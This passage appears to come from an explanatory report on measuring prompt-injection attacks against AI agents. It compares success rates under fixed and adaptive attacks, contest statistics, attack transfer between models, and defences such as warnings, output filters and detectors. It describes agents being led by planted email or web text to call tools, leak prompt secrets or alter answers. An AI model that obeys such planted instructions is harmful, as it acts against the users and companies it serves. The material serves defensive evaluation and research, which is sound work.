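A fixed set of attacks is better at revealing a model's weaknesses when the attacks are more varied. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest on GPT-5, which had not been a target in the contest, and 22.8% of the emails made it call the email-sending tool. Attacks from the usual agent benchmarks succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. But the replay doesn't show how often attackers would have succeeded if they had been able to revise their emails against GPT-5.

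Google's best result came from adding a warning after the retrieved text, telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information. This cut the calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning could also stop a user from sending a passport number to a travel agent. Google suspects the warning works better on this simple test than against more complex attacks.

### Models from 2026

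Newer models also do much worse once the attacker adapts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 web tasks. The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks against each of the seven models tested. After the attacker revised them, they worked on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

Attacks that only had to alter the answer succeeded on 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5, compared with 8% and 29% for attacks that had to change something in an application. The higher rates matter for attacks like Måløy's, where the altered text is the harm.

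*IterInject* (2026) shows how much feedback helps attackers. Across four open models and 992 cases, the initial injections succeeded 19 times. After a program revised them based on the models' behaviour, the number of successes rose to 635.

Some adaptive tests give much lower figures. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 10 of 1,187 cases. But in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a different attacker made GPT-5.4 reveal every secret in its prompt within ten rounds. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that attackers described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength.

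A low attack success rate can mean that the model is strong or that the attacker is weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that an attacking model that learns by trial and error can stay weak because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. After the attacker was trained on models that were easier to attack, it succeeded against leading ones.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also reports a defence that held, a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. None of the 15,000 attacks got past it. The paper compared nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Such a filter suits a password, which the developer can program it to look for. A filter for a company drive is harder to write because nobody has a list of every confidential fact.

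### From one attempt to many

A 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts only if the attempts are independent. In a contest with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts, they were far from independent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been evenly spread and independent, each with a 0.5% chance, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and further attempts on the harder ones achieved little.

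When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly measures how hard it is to find a text that works. Once an attacker has found one, the risk to the next person who receives it is much higher.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures the share of scenarios that resist the first *k* adaptive attempts. This measure avoids the assumption of independence and includes the number of attempts in the result.

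### How much access a real attacker has

Defenders can object that these tests give attackers more help than they would have in practice. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and the exact action they had to cause, and describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Google assumed that the assistant always retrieved the planted text and that nobody limited or monitored the attempts. It also tested the model without the extra safeguards in its public product. *The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately assumes ample computing power because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power is needed to break it.

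An attacker who shares a file with a company usually knows much less than the attackers in these tests. If nothing happens, the assistant may not have retrieved the file, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have ignored the instructions in it. Without knowing which, the attacker can't tell what to change.

Repeated attempts also risk discovery. The detectors in Microsoft's contest flagged about half of all emails. If each email independently had a 50% chance of escaping detection, an attacker would send ten without an alert only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰). A company that investigated its alerts could therefore stop an attacker well before the 89 failures that successful teams averaged against the weakest detector. But people are less likely to act on alerts from a detector that also flags many harmless emails.

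The defenders' reply is weaker against an attacker who practises using their own account, because this provides much of the feedback that contest participants had, though not a particular company's settings. An attacker can also practise on a different model. In Dziemian and colleagues' sample, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model they tried, at rates between 44% and 81%.

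The adaptive tests therefore show fairly well what a patient attacker can prepare, but they are a poor guide to how often companies will be attacked. A newer contest should be closer to real conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest against production agent harnesses, the software through which companies give these models their tools.
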